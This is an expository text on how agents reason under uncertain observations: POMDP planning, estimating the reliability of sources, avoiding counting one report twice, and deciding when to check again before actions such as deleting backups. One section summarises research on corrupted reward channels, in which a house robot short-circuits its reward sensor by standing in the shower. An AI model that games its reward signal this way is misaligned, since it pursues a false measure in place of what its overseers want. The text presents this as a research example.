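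Information is valuable because the value function is convex in the agent's belief. Before a report arrives, the average of the beliefs the agent might hold afterwards equals its current belief. Because of the convexity, the average value at those later beliefs is at least the value at the current one. A free report therefore never lowers the expected value, as long as the agent interprets it correctly.

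For example, suppose that the agent's belief is 0.85 and that it will take one more action. Without another report, its best choice is to listen, which gives a reward of −1. If it first receives a free report, there is a 74.5% chance that its belief will rise to 0.97, where opening a door has an expected reward of 6.7, and a 25.5% chance that its belief will fall to 0.5, where the best choice still gives −1. The expected reward with the report is therefore 4.7, an improvement of 5.7, which is well above the 1 that the agent usually loses by listening.

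Now suppose the belief is 0.5. One report moves it to 0.85 or 0.15, and at either value the agent still shouldn't open a door. The value curve is flat over this range, so a single report is worth nothing when only one action remains. It is valuable only because it can make a second report decisive. A planner that assessed reports one at a time would miss this, which is why Kaelbling and colleagues describe optimal behaviour as similar to a value-of-information calculation, but more complex.

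### What an exact solution costs

Updating a belief takes less computation than finding the best policy. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun report in *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* that robots can track beliefs over a million states in real time, but that computing the best policy exactly appears infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

Exact planning over beliefs is hard for two reasons. The "curse of dimensionality" is that a belief over n states is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the policy has to cover all of it. The "curse of history" is that the number of possible sequences of actions and reports grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The tiger problem has only three actions and two reports, but a plan must specify what to do after each possible report, so there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step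 plans. Most can be discarded because, at every belief, some other plan is at least as good. Only five of the 27 two-step plans remain. Exact algorithms save work by discarding plans this way, but in the worst case too many remain.

Cassandra and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that finding the best policy for a plan with a fixed number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for PSPACE-complete problems. Cassandra and colleagues' algorithm took just under half an hour on their largest example, which had 23 states.

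If the agent acts indefinitely, the value curve can have infinitely many straight pieces. A long enough finite plan approximates the curve to any desired accuracy, but the exact policy may have no finite description. In some problems with only two states, the optimal agent must keep a count that can grow without limit, so no finite plan graph is enough. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, fix the size of the graph in advance and search for the best one of that size. This search is still intractable in general, but further restrictions on the problem or the policy make it much easier.

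Point-based methods attack the curse of history. Pineau and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with a small set of beliefs, often just the agent's initial one.
2. It improves its estimate of the value at each of these beliefs and keeps only the best plan for each, so the number of plans never exceeds the number of beliefs.
3. It simulates actions and reports to find other beliefs that the agent could reach, and adds some of them to the set.
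4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until time runs out or the estimate is good enough.

For a belief outside the set, the agent uses the stored plan with the highest value at that belief. Pineau and colleagues solved problems with about 1,000 states, ten times more than researchers usually tested at the time.

They also prove that the error is at most (R_max − R_min) × δ / (1 − γ)², where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards and δ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in the set. Adding well-chosen beliefs lowers this bound, but it can still be very loose. In the tiger problem with γ = 0.95 and beliefs spaced 0.01 apart, the bound is 440, while an agent that found the treasure every time, forever, would collect only 200. The main evidence for these methods is therefore their performance in experiments.

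SARSOP is a later point-based solver that is more selective about which beliefs it samples. It concentrates on beliefs near those the agent would reach by acting optimally (Hsu, Lee and Rong, 2016, *Accelerating Point-Based POMDP Algorithms through Successive Approximations of the Optimal Reachable Space*). The solver doesn't know the optimal policy in advance, so it refines its estimate of this region as it runs. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008), in *SARSOP*, tested it on simulated robot tasks such as grasping and target tracking, and it substantially outperformed one of the fastest point-based solvers then available on most of them.

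POMCP, the method in Silver and Veness's *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, plans only for the agent's current belief. It represents that belief as a random sample of states, simulates many possible futures from the sample, and uses the results to choose the next action. It needs a simulator that generates states, reports and rewards, but not a table of probabilities. Silver and Veness applied it to versions of Battleship, with about 10¹⁸ states, and Pac-Man, with about 10⁵⁶.

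Sampling has a drawback for an agent that receives false reports. If the true state has a probability of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 states will almost certainly omit it, although an exact update would have kept it. The agent's belief can then exclude the true state, as happened with the set-based planners.

### Shortcuts that trust the next observation

Other planners save computation by simplifying what the agent knows now or will observe later. The crudest approach is to assume the most likely state is the true one and take the best action for it. In the tiger problem, this agent opens a door as soon as it believes the tiger is more likely to be behind the other one. At a belief of 0.85, opening the door gives an average reward of −6.5.

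QMDP is less crude. *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (Platt, Tedrake and colleagues) traces it to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). For each action, QMDP calculates the value in every state as if the agent could see the state from the next step onwards. It then averages these values using the current belief and picks the action with the highest average. This accounts for present uncertainty, so QMDP doesn't open a door at a belief of 0.85. But it assumes the uncertainty will vanish after one step whatever the agent does, so it assigns no value to getting a report. Cassandra and colleagues note that such policies never act to gain information.

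In the original tiger problem, a QMDP agent does listen whenever its belief is below 0.90, because it expects the tiger's position to become visible and listening loses the least reward in the meantime. The flaw appears if we add a fourth action, waiting, which loses no reward and produces no report. The agent now prefers waiting to listening at every belief. It starts at 0.5 and waits forever, because it learns nothing by waiting. An agent that listened until one side led by two reports would get a reward of about 4 per game.

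Platt and colleagues avoid this problem with a planner that instead assumes each future observation will be the one that currently seems most likely. The planner also tracks how much the observation should reduce the agent's uncertainty, so it can account for the benefit of looking. In the tiger problem, this planner could plan to listen twice, assuming the reports will agree, and then open a door. The reports agree 74.5% of the time, and when they don't, it would have to plan again.

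In the main experiment, a simulated robot must reach a target but can locate itself accurately only in the light. The variance of its position readings is 12.5 at the target and falls to zero along a line 5 units away. The planner sends the robot away from the target and into the light, then back once its position estimate is accurate. In one run, the robot's initial estimate was (2, 2), but its true position was (2.5, 0). It moved in the wrong direction at first, corrected its estimate as the light improved, and then followed a nearly straight path to the target. The planner makes a new plan whenever the estimated position drifts too far from the planned one.

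In *Domain and Plan Representation for Task and Motion Planning in Uncertain Domains*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe a robot that searches a house for a ringing alarm. Their planner plans as if it could choose the result of a check, but assigns a higher cost to less likely results. If checking a room has a cost of 1 and a probability p of finding the alarm, the planner uses a cost of 1/p, which is 1.25 for a room with a 0.8 chance and 5 for a room with a 0.2 chance. In their longer example, the robot enters the most likely room, hears nothing, and makes a new plan to try the next room. It then misjudges the position of the door twice before getting through.

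The robot treats its readings of the door's position as noisy, but assumes that checking a room shows for certain whether the alarm is there. If it failed to hear a ringing alarm, it would rule out the right room, just as a contingent planner would. Replanning wouldn't correct this, because the robot makes a new plan only when a report differs from what it expected or a step fails, and the new plan starts from the same false belief.

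Replanning can also come too late, for example after someone has left home without the umbrella. Platt and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type can't hedge against unlikely but very harmful outcomes, although they work well when nothing terrible can happen.

### The observation model has to be correct

If an agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world and its observations, the probabilities in the belief are the true ones, and the reward it expects is the reward it will receive on average. Kaelbling and colleagues use this point to explain why the agent isn't rewarded just for believing that the world is in a good state, even though the Bellman equation contains only beliefs. Every guarantee in this section depends on the agent computing its belief from a correct model. Pineau and colleagues assume a known model when they prove their error bound. POMCP draws its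 reports from a simulator, which has to produce false ones at the right rate. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez can show that their robot will eventually find a door only if its belief updates are exact.

In the table for the tiger problem, an agent that believes listening is 85% accurate opens a door at a lead of two and expects to gain 6.7. If the true accuracy is 65%, it loses 14.7 on average. Checking its calculations would not reveal the mistake, because they are correct for the accuracy it assumed.

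The model also has to allow for persistent errors, such as an inspector missing the same blemish twice. Suppose that in 15% of games an echo makes the tiger sound as if it is on the wrong side for the whole game. The belief should stay at 0.85 no matter how often the agent listens, but a planner using the standard model would reach 0.97 after two matching reports and open a door. A POMDP can represent this error if the designer makes the echo part of the state, which gives four states instead of two, but the designer has to know that echoes are possible.

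## Working out how reliable a source is

In the widget factory problem, inspection has a stated miss rate of 10%, and in the tiger problem, listening has a stated accuracy of 85%. A backup tool or a search engine usually comes without such a figure, so the agent or its developer has to estimate one.

### Calibration against known answers

The most direct method is *calibration*, which means asking the source questions with known answers and counting its errors. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models calibration as one of several strategies for getting good evidence from a doubtful instrument. In one example, archaeologists test a dating technique on artefacts that have their dates chiselled into them.

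The test cases have to include the condition in which the error can occur. To find out how often a backup tool returns "complete" for an incomplete backup, a developer has to run it on incomplete backups, because even a thousand tests on complete ones can't produce that error.

In the deletion example with a loss of 1,000, the tool's false-alarm rate had to be below 9%. A tool with a rate of exactly 9% would get through 32 tests without a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is lower needs about 32 such tests. A single decision requires fewer tests because it depends only on the average of the rates the agent considers possible. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, this average is 1/(n + 2) after n tests without a false alarm, and it drops below 9% after ten. But if the agent then makes a hundred deletions, an error in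 this estimate affects them all.

### Error rates that vary

A measured rate applies only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose the tool's false-alarm rate is 2% for small databases and 40% for large ones, and one in ten of the incomplete backups in the test is of a large database. The overall rate is then 5.8%, well below the limit. But an agent that needs disk space will probably start with the largest databases, where deleting after a "complete" message has an expected value of about −33.

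A test could easily have missed the fault in GitLab's backup job, because the job would presumably have succeeded on a test server that had the data directory it looked for.

If the agent can see which condition it is in, it can use a separate error rate for each. A POMDP's observation model already allows this. Collecting enough data is difficult, though, since running 32 tests in each of 20 conditions would take 640 tests.

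Error rates can also change over time, for example when a vendor updates a tool, and some tests of language-model agents change a tool's reliability partway through a task. An agent can model this with a transition probability, as it models any other change in the world. Suppose a working tool has a 2% chance of breaking each day and nobody repairs it. An agent that starts out 90% sure the tool works should be only 49% sure after 30 days without a check. The 2% is a guess unless someone has kept a record of past failures.

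### Reliability as part of the belief

An agent can keep learning how reliable a source is as it works if it treats that reliability as part of the state, like the echo in the tiger problem. The agent then assigns a probability to each combination of a true or false claim and a reliable or unreliable source.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either fully reliable or completely random. A reliable source asserts a claim only if it is true, and always does so when it is. A random source asserts the claim with probability a, whether or not it is true. Let h be the prior probability of the claim and r the prior probability that the source is reliable, or the agent's *trust* in it. If the source reports directly on the claim and asserts it, Bayes' rule gives

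belief in the claim = h × (r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r)),

trust in the source = hr / (hr + a(1 − r)).

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to a source being reliable and 0.01 to a claim being true. A reliable source asserts the claim only when it is true, while an unreliable source answers at random and asserts it half the time. Out of 10,000 cases, the source is reliable in 9,000 and asserts the claim in the 90 of those where it is true. In the other 1,000, it asserts the claim 500 times, and the claim is true in 5 of those. Of the 590 assertions, 95 are therefore true and 90 come from a reliable source. When the source asserts the claim, the agent's belief in it rises only to 0.16, and its trust in the source falls from 0.9 to 0.15.

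Different priors, or a different value of a, change the result considerably:

| Prior of the claim | Chance that a random source asserts it | Belief in the claim afterwards | Trust in the source afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

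Trust in a source rises when a working source would be more likely than a broken one to give the answer received (h > a), and falls when it would be less likely (h < a). An improbable "yes" from a doubtful tool is therefore weak evidence, because a broken tool could easily return "yes". An equally improbable but very specific answer, such as the one correct file name out of a thousand, is strong evidence because a source answering at random would hardly ever produce it.

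The agent has to store the probability of each combination of claim and source reliability, because the overall probabilities of the two are not enough. Suppose the source from the first row repeats its claim, and that a random source would answer afresh each time. The probability of the claim should rise to 0.27, and trust in the source should recover to 0.26. An agent that had stored only the overall probabilities, 0.16 for the claim and 0.15 for reliability, and treated them as independent would get 0.21 and 0.05, because it would have lost the information that, after the first report, the source can be reliable only if the claim is true.

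Consistent answers are some evidence that a source isn't random. If a second, independent source with a trust of 0.9 had made the claim instead, belief would have risen to 0.78. But Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second report from the same source is more useful when 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 1, that is, when the source is probably unreliable (low r) and random sources seldom assert such claims (low a).

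They also find cases in which a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different consequence of the hypothesis, can make the hypothesis less probable. This tends to happen when the instrument was not trusted much to begin with, instruments that report at random usually give positive reports, and the consequences were unlikely even if the hypothesis was true. For example, if a monitoring tool returns "ok" for every check, including checks that often fail, it increasingly looks as if the tool would return "ok" whatever the state of the system.

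### When distrust protects a false belief

The fall in trust from 0.9 to 0.15 is correct if the prior of 0.01 is correct. In that case, 495 of the 590 assertions are false, so an agent that accepted them would usually be wrong. Similarly, a thermometer that reads 60 degrees Celsius in an occupied living room is probably broken.

If the prior is wrong, however, the same calculation makes the error harder to correct. GitLab's engineers assumed that their backups were working. Suppose they had given total failure a probability of 0.01 and a monitor a 0.9 probability of being reliable. If the monitor had correctly reported total failure, they would still have been 84% sure that the backups worked, and 85% sure that the monitor was unreliable. If it had wrongly reported that the backups were working, their trust in it would have risen to 0.95.

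The engineers would also trust the monitor less on other subjects. If it then reported something they considered equally likely to be true or false, their belief would rise only from 0.50 to 0.58. Before the monitor's correct warning, the same report would have raised it to 0.95. An agent with a confident false belief can therefore come to distrust its best sources.

An agent can resolve this by getting evidence about the source that doesn't depend on the disputed claim. Suppose the engineers had tested the monitor after the warning on five systems whose condition they knew, and that a monitor giving random answers would pass each test half the time. If it passed all five, the odds that it was reliable would be multiplied by 32. Their trust in the monitor and their belief that the backups had failed would both rise from 0.15 to 0.85.

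If there are no known cases, the engineers could compare the monitor with another doubtful instrument, but Bovens and Hartmann show that agreement between the two can lower trust in the monitor. Suppose the agent gives the monitor a 0.5 probability of being reliable and the other instrument 0.6, and a broken instrument reports at random, giving a positive report half the time. Both instruments report that the same two independent facts are true. If each fact had a prior probability of 0.5, trust in the monitor rises to 0.74. If each had a prior of 0.1, it falls to 0.21, because agreement on two implausible facts suggests that both instruments are broken.

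The model leaves out sources that lie and sources that are right most of the time. Bovens and Hartmann also warn that its independence assumptions need to be relaxed if an unreliable instrument accurately measures something other than what it is supposed to measure. The inspection of the painted widget did this, because it detected blemishes rather than flaws.

### Learning error rates without known answers

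When several sources answer many of the same questions, an agent can estimate their error rates even if it doesn't know any of the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for doing this with patient records, which can contain errors of measurement. It alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the error rates:

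1. Guess the true answer to each question, for example by taking the majority answer.
2. Estimate each source's error rates by comparing its answers with the current estimates of the truth.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer, giving more weight to the sources that now appear more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The procedure produces an error matrix for each source. The matrix gives the probability of each possible response for each true answer, according to Toloka's documentation for *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*. For yes-or-no questions, it contains the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure.

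It may seem impossible to measure errors without knowing the truth, but the pattern of agreement between the sources contains the information. Suppose that source A is right 90% of the time and sources B and C 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that "yes" and "no" are equally common and equally easy to get right. A then agrees with B on 66% of questions and with C on 66%, while B and C agree with each other on only 58%. To recover A's accuracy from these figures, let m be twice an agreement rate minus 1. Then

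(2 × accuracy of A − 1)² = m(A,B) × m(A,C) / m(B,C) = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64,

so A's accuracy is 0.9. It could also be 0.1, since three sources that were wrong as often as these are right would agree equally often. To choose between the two solutions, the agent has to assume that most of its sources are better than chance.

With these accuracies, the agent should accept A's answer even when both other sources disagree with it. The odds in favour of A's answer are 9 to 5.4, which gives it a probability of 0.62. A simple majority vote would choose the other answer.

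Now suppose that search tools B and C read from the same database. Each is still right 70% of the time, but they always give the same answer. They form the majority on every question, so step 2 gives both an estimated accuracy of 100%. A agrees with them 66% of the time, so its estimated accuracy is 66%. The best source is therefore rated the worst, and further rounds don't change this because the estimates fit the data perfectly. More questions would not help either, because the calculation relies on the assumption that errors are independent, and nothing in the data contradicts it.

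### Admitting a doubtful report at a discount

Sometimes an agent isn't even sure which report it received. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) gives the example of a medical test read in the dark. The disease affects 1% of people. The test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't, so a positive result raises the probability of disease to about 15%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.1%. In the dark, the reader is only 80% certain that the result is positive.

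*Jeffrey conditioning*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, averages the two possible conclusions:

0.8 × 0.154 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.12.

*Virtual evidence*, a method of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, treats the glimpse as a noisy sensor reading that was four times (0.8/0.2) as likely if the result was positive as if it was negative. Bayes' rule then gives a 3% probability of disease.

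The answers differ because the 80% means something different in each method. *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) analyses and unifies the two methods. It explains, in a passage Jacobs quotes, that Jeffrey's method requires the belief that results from the evidence, while Pearl's requires only the strength of the evidence. Only about 6% of tests are positive, so a glimpse that favours "positive" by four to one should leave the reader just 20% sure that the result was positive. Putting 20% instead of 80% into Jeffrey's formula also gives 3%.

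*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) reports that many researchers are reluctant to recommend Jeffrey's update over Pearl's, or the reverse. Jacobs suggests that Jeffrey's is suited to correcting a belief and Pearl's to improving one, but admits that this distinction is vague. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) associates Pearl's with an individual who has had a couple of tests, and Jeffrey's with a population that has had many.

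For an agent with tools, the choice between virtual evidence and Jeffrey's method usually depends on what the tool supplies. Virtual evidence is the natural choice for miss and false-alarm rates, because they describe the strength of a report. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* also proves that free uncertain evidence never has a negative expected value if the agent accepts it this way and the possible pieces of evidence form a partition (exactly one of them will occur). Jeffrey's method fits when another agent has already weighed all the evidence and supplies a final probability. Jacobs describes a multi-agent model that requires this method, in which an agent replaces its own belief about a shared variable with the belief of the agent that contacts it. If a tool reports only "80% confident", the developer has to find out whether that number is the strength of the report or a final probability.

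The methods also treat a series of reports differently. Pearl's method accumulates reports in any order, whereas with Jeffrey's rule the order matters and a later figure for the same variable replaces an earlier one. If the reader takes a second, independent glimpse of the test that is just as favourable, Pearl's method raises the probability of disease from 3% to 8%. Applying Jeffrey's rule again with the same 80% changes nothing.

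### Counting one report twice

The rise to 8% would be a mistake if the second glimpse were a copy of the first. Agents can easily make this mistake because one report can reach them by several routes. A backup tool may return "complete", and a status page and a sub-agent's summary may then repeat that result.

In the deletion example, one message raised the odds that the backup was complete fivefold, to 45 to 1, but the agent needed 100 to 1 before deleting. If it reads the same message on the status page and counts it as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by five again, to 225 to 1. It calculates that deletion is worth about +5.5 and goes ahead. The true value is still −12 because the repeated message adds no evidence that the backup is complete.

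To avoid this, the agent has to record where each report originated and update only once per origin, so that a faithful copy of a report it has already used leaves its belief unchanged. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) likewise identifies independence as the assumption that separates Pearl's rule from Jeffrey's when there are several pieces of evidence. Jeffrey's rule ignores repeated figures, but this doesn't solve the problem because it would also ignore a genuine second test with the same result.

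### When nothing limits the errors

Every method so far assumes something about how a source can fail. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens without such assumptions. A reinforcement learning agent learns from numerical rewards, which are also observations that can be false. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

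In one model of corrupted rewards, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns it into the reward the agent observes. The measure of performance is *regret*, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than it could have with full knowledge. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

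The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Wherever the true reward is r in the original, it is 1 − r in the mirror, and the corruption is reversed so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it misses in the other. The robot may suspect that the reward for showering is false and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows, the reward for cakes is the false one. Likewise, if any pattern of errors is possible in tool outputs, no set of outputs can show which tool is right.

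More favorable assumptions don't necessarily help the agent. Everitt and colleagues next limited the number of corrupt states and assumed that the agent could reach every state and stay there, and that many states had high rewards. They tested these assumptions on a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. For some sets of possible worlds, its average regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that could be corrupt. With 100 such states, the limit is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent can learn about a state's reward only by being in that state, so no other observation can contradict a corrupt state's false reading.

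The agent can learn again if it can observe a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is really worth. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. At most q of those observations can be wrong, so the majority must be right. If q is 1, three observations are enough.

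This guarantee doesn't require independent errors. The corrupt states can all give the same false answer, provided there are no more than q of them. But it does require knowing q. If two of an agent's three search tools share a database, one fault can corrupt both, so q is 2 and the agent would need at least five tools. If its developer assumed that q was 1, the majority vote would return the shared error, just as Dawid and Skene's method did.

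Agents that can't get such cross-checks can still limit the damage by choosing less greedily. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that picks at random from all the states with a high observed reward. This helps because an agent that always seeks the highest reading will go straight to a false one. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and their other assumptions hold, the random agent's average regret is at most about 0.06.

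## Deciding when to check again

A second report can show that the first was false, but every check takes time and often money. An agent that re-reads every file and confirms every instruction will get little done, so it has to decide which checks are worth making.

### What a check is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after a report instead of before it, leaving out the cost of getting the report. If U(a, s) is the value of taking action a in state s, then

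VOI = Σ over o of P(o) × [ max over a of Σ over s of P(s | o) × U(a, s) ] − max over a of Σ over s of P(s) × U(a, s).

The first part is the value of the best action after each possible report, averaged over the reports. The second part is the value of the best action with no report. The agent should check if the VOI is greater than the cost of checking.

In the deletion example, the backup is complete with probability 0.9, the tool has a false-alarm rate of 20% and no misses, and a correct deletion gains 10. If a wrong deletion loses 100, an agent without the tool should leave the database alone, which gains 0. Over 1,000 occasions, an agent that deletes whenever the tool returns "complete" gains 9,000 from 900 correct deletions and loses 2,000 from 20 wrong ones. The tool's message is therefore worth 7 per occasion, and the agent should query the tool if doing so loses less than 7.

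If a wrong deletion loses 1,000, the agent should leave the database alone whichever message it gets, so the message is worth nothing. A more accurate tool may also be worth nothing. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the tool would be right on 99% of these occasions, but an agent that acted on its "complete" messages would lose 1 per occasion on average, so it would do better to ignore them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the tool would be worth 4.

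A check has value only if the agent might act differently because of the tool's message, a principle that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit to Ronald Howard's work in 1966. Their paper, *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, proves that if a check is scored by how much it reduces the expected risk of the action the agent already has in mind, the score is always zero before costs. The message leaves the agent's belief unchanged on average, so an agent that was going to delete the database anyway would face the same average risk with or without it.

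An agent that already intends to act can benefit only from a check that might give it a reason not to. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) presents BlackSwan, a method that looks for evidence against a proposed action before the agent takes it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent using BlackSwan scored 12.7 percentage points higher than the same agent without verification. This comparison supports checking before acting, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking for contrary evidence in particular.

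As in the tiger problem, an agent that assesses checks one at a time can miss two checks that are worth making together. Suppose a wrong deletion loses 1,000 and the backup tool's errors are independent. If the agent deletes only after two "complete" messages, it makes 900 correct deletions and 4 wrong ones in 1,000 occasions, for an average gain of 5 per occasion.

Wang and colleagues' program AMV-Guard addresses this problem. It sits between an agent's planner and its tools, and decides whether to check the remembered facts behind each action. If no single check is worthwhile on its own, it looks for one that would become worthwhile when followed by a second. In one configuration on ToolSandbox, a benchmark with simulated tools for messaging and phone settings, this extra step raised the share of safe actions that the program let through from 17% to 100%. The program let through no harmful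 actions either way.

### Wald's sequential test

The mathematician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for longer series of checks during the Second World War. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis had brought him a problem about comparing two designs of naval projectile. The standard method fixed the number of test firings in advance, and a navy captain had objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer much sooner. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published a solution, the *sequential probability ratio test*. It decides between two hypotheses as follows:

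1. For each report, divide its probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second, and take the logarithm.
2. Add the result to a running total.
3. Accept the first hypothesis if the total reaches an upper threshold, accept the second if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise get another report.

Let α be the acceptable chance of choosing the first hypothesis when the second is true, and β the acceptable chance of the opposite error. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), which uses the test to decide when a debate between language models has reached agreement, gives the thresholds as

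upper = log((1 − β) / α), lower = log(β / (1 − α)).

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. In the tiger problem, where listening is 85% accurate, each report moves the total up or down by log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. If the agent accepts a 5% chance of either error, the thresholds are ±2.94, so it needs two more reports pointing to one door than to the other. If it accepts only a 1% chance, the thresholds are ±4.60, and it needs three more.

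Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates at least as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average. For example, an agent that listens until one side leads by three reports picks the wrong door 0.55% of the time and listens 4.2 times on average. An agent that fixes the number of reports in advance and follows the majority needs nine to be about as accurate.

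### One round of the tiger problem

Wald's formulas start from acceptable error rates. If the agent knows what each error and each check would cost, it can calculate the best stopping point directly. In the tiger problem, opening the right door gains 10, opening the tiger's door loses 100 and listening loses 1. Consider a single round with no discounting, in which the agent listens until one side leads by k reports and then opens the other door. The chance that it opens the right door is

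P = 0.85^k / (0.85^k + 0.15^k).

Each report moves the lead 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 towards the tiger's true side on average. When the agent stops, the lead is k in the right direction with probability P and k in the wrong direction otherwise, which averages k(2P − 1). The average number of reports is therefore

N = k(2P − 1) / 0.7,

and the value of the whole round is 10P − 100(1 − P) − N.

| Lead before opening (k) | Chance of the right door | Value of opening | Average number of listens | Value of the round |
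|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | +9.9 | 5.7 | +4.2 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | +10.0 | 7.1 | +2.8 |

Waiting for a lead of three instead of two takes about 1.6 more listens and makes opening a door worth 2.7 more. Waiting for a lead of four takes another 1.5 listens but adds only 0.5, because the agent already picks the right door more than 99% of the time with a lead of three. If it waited for a lead of seven, it would listen ten times on average, and the penalties for listening would cancel out the treasure.

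The agent can make the same comparison during the round. With a lead of three, opening the door is worth 9.4, while listening again is worth 8.6, even if the agent makes the best choice after every later report. One contradictory report would reduce the lead to two, which still favours the same door, so the agent would need several more to change its choice.

Stopping at a lead of three is best if the penalty for each listen is between about 0.34 and 1.75. If the penalty is lower, the agent should wait for a larger lead, and if it is higher, a lead of two is better.

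### When the second report copies the first

These calculations assume that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that the second query returns a copy of the first report half the time, perhaps because a cache has stored it, and a fresh report otherwise. If the first report is correct, the second agrees with it 92.5% of the time (50% from copies and 42.5% from fresh reports). If the first is wrong, the second agrees 57.5% of the time. After two matching reports, the belief is therefore

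0.85 × 0.925 / (0.85 × 0.925 + 0.15 × 0.575) = 0.90.

If the reports were independent, the probability would be 0.97. An agent that assumes independence will value opening the door at about +6.7 and open it, but opening it is worth about −0.9, so the agent will lose on average. The reports may seem reassuring because they agree 87% of the time, whereas independent reports would agree 74.5% of the time.

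A less accurate source can be a better choice for the second query. Suppose the agent has heard one report, can make only one more query, and may leave both doors closed for a value of 0. Querying the same source again is worth nothing, because the agent should leave the doors closed whatever the answer. An independent source that is right only 75% of the time would agree with the first report 67.5% of the time. If it agrees, the agent's belief rises to 0.94 and opening the door is worth 3.9, so the query is worth about 2.6.

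Correlated errors also undermine Wald's stopping rule. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that a test with two fixed thresholds is generally suboptimal unless the observations are independent given the state. When reports are copied, the running total leaves out relevant information about which ones share an origin.

An agent with many sources may not need all of them. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to answer a yes-or-no question by querying language models that differ in accuracy, price and speed. It proves that when the required confidence is very high, a policy that uses at most two models is close to the best possible. One model specializes in confirming "yes" and the other in confirming "no", and the policy queries the specialist for whichever answer currently seems more likely. Relying on the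 best single model can be arbitrarily more expensive.

The deletion example shows why specialists help. The backup tool is a good choice if the agent suspects that the backup is incomplete, because the tool's "not complete" message is never false. If the agent suspects that the backup is complete, restoring it on a spare server is a better check. The restore might fail for unrelated reasons, but it would rarely succeed with an incomplete backup.

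Li and colleagues assume that the models' accuracies are known. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) instead describes a method that learns which of several cheap verifiers to use by comparing some of their verdicts with correct answers from an expensive oracle. The method also aims to keep false acceptance and false rejection rates below set limits.

### Actions that double as checks

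The agent can also learn from its ordinary actions. Kaelbling and colleagues mention an agent that is fairly sure of the combination to a lock and may try it before looking for better information. If the combination works, the agent has finished the job, and if it doesn't, the agent has learned that the combination is wrong and lost little. Trying it would be a bad idea if the lock sealed itself after one wrong attempt.

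After a tool returns "saved", an agent can read back the stored record, which is a separate observation from the success message. Suppose 5% of "saved" messages are false, an unnoticed failure costs $100, and repeating the save costs $2. Catching a failure therefore saves $98, and a read-back that catches every failure is worth 0.05 × $98 = $4.90. If half of the reads come from a cache that holds the new value even when the save failed, the read-back catches only half of the failures and is worth $2.45. An agent that receives an error after sending a payment should likewise look for the payment in the account's records before trying again.

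A read-back shows whether a change happened, but not whether it was the right change. At GitLab, a read-back would have shown that the engineer's command had removed the files, but not that they were on the wrong server.

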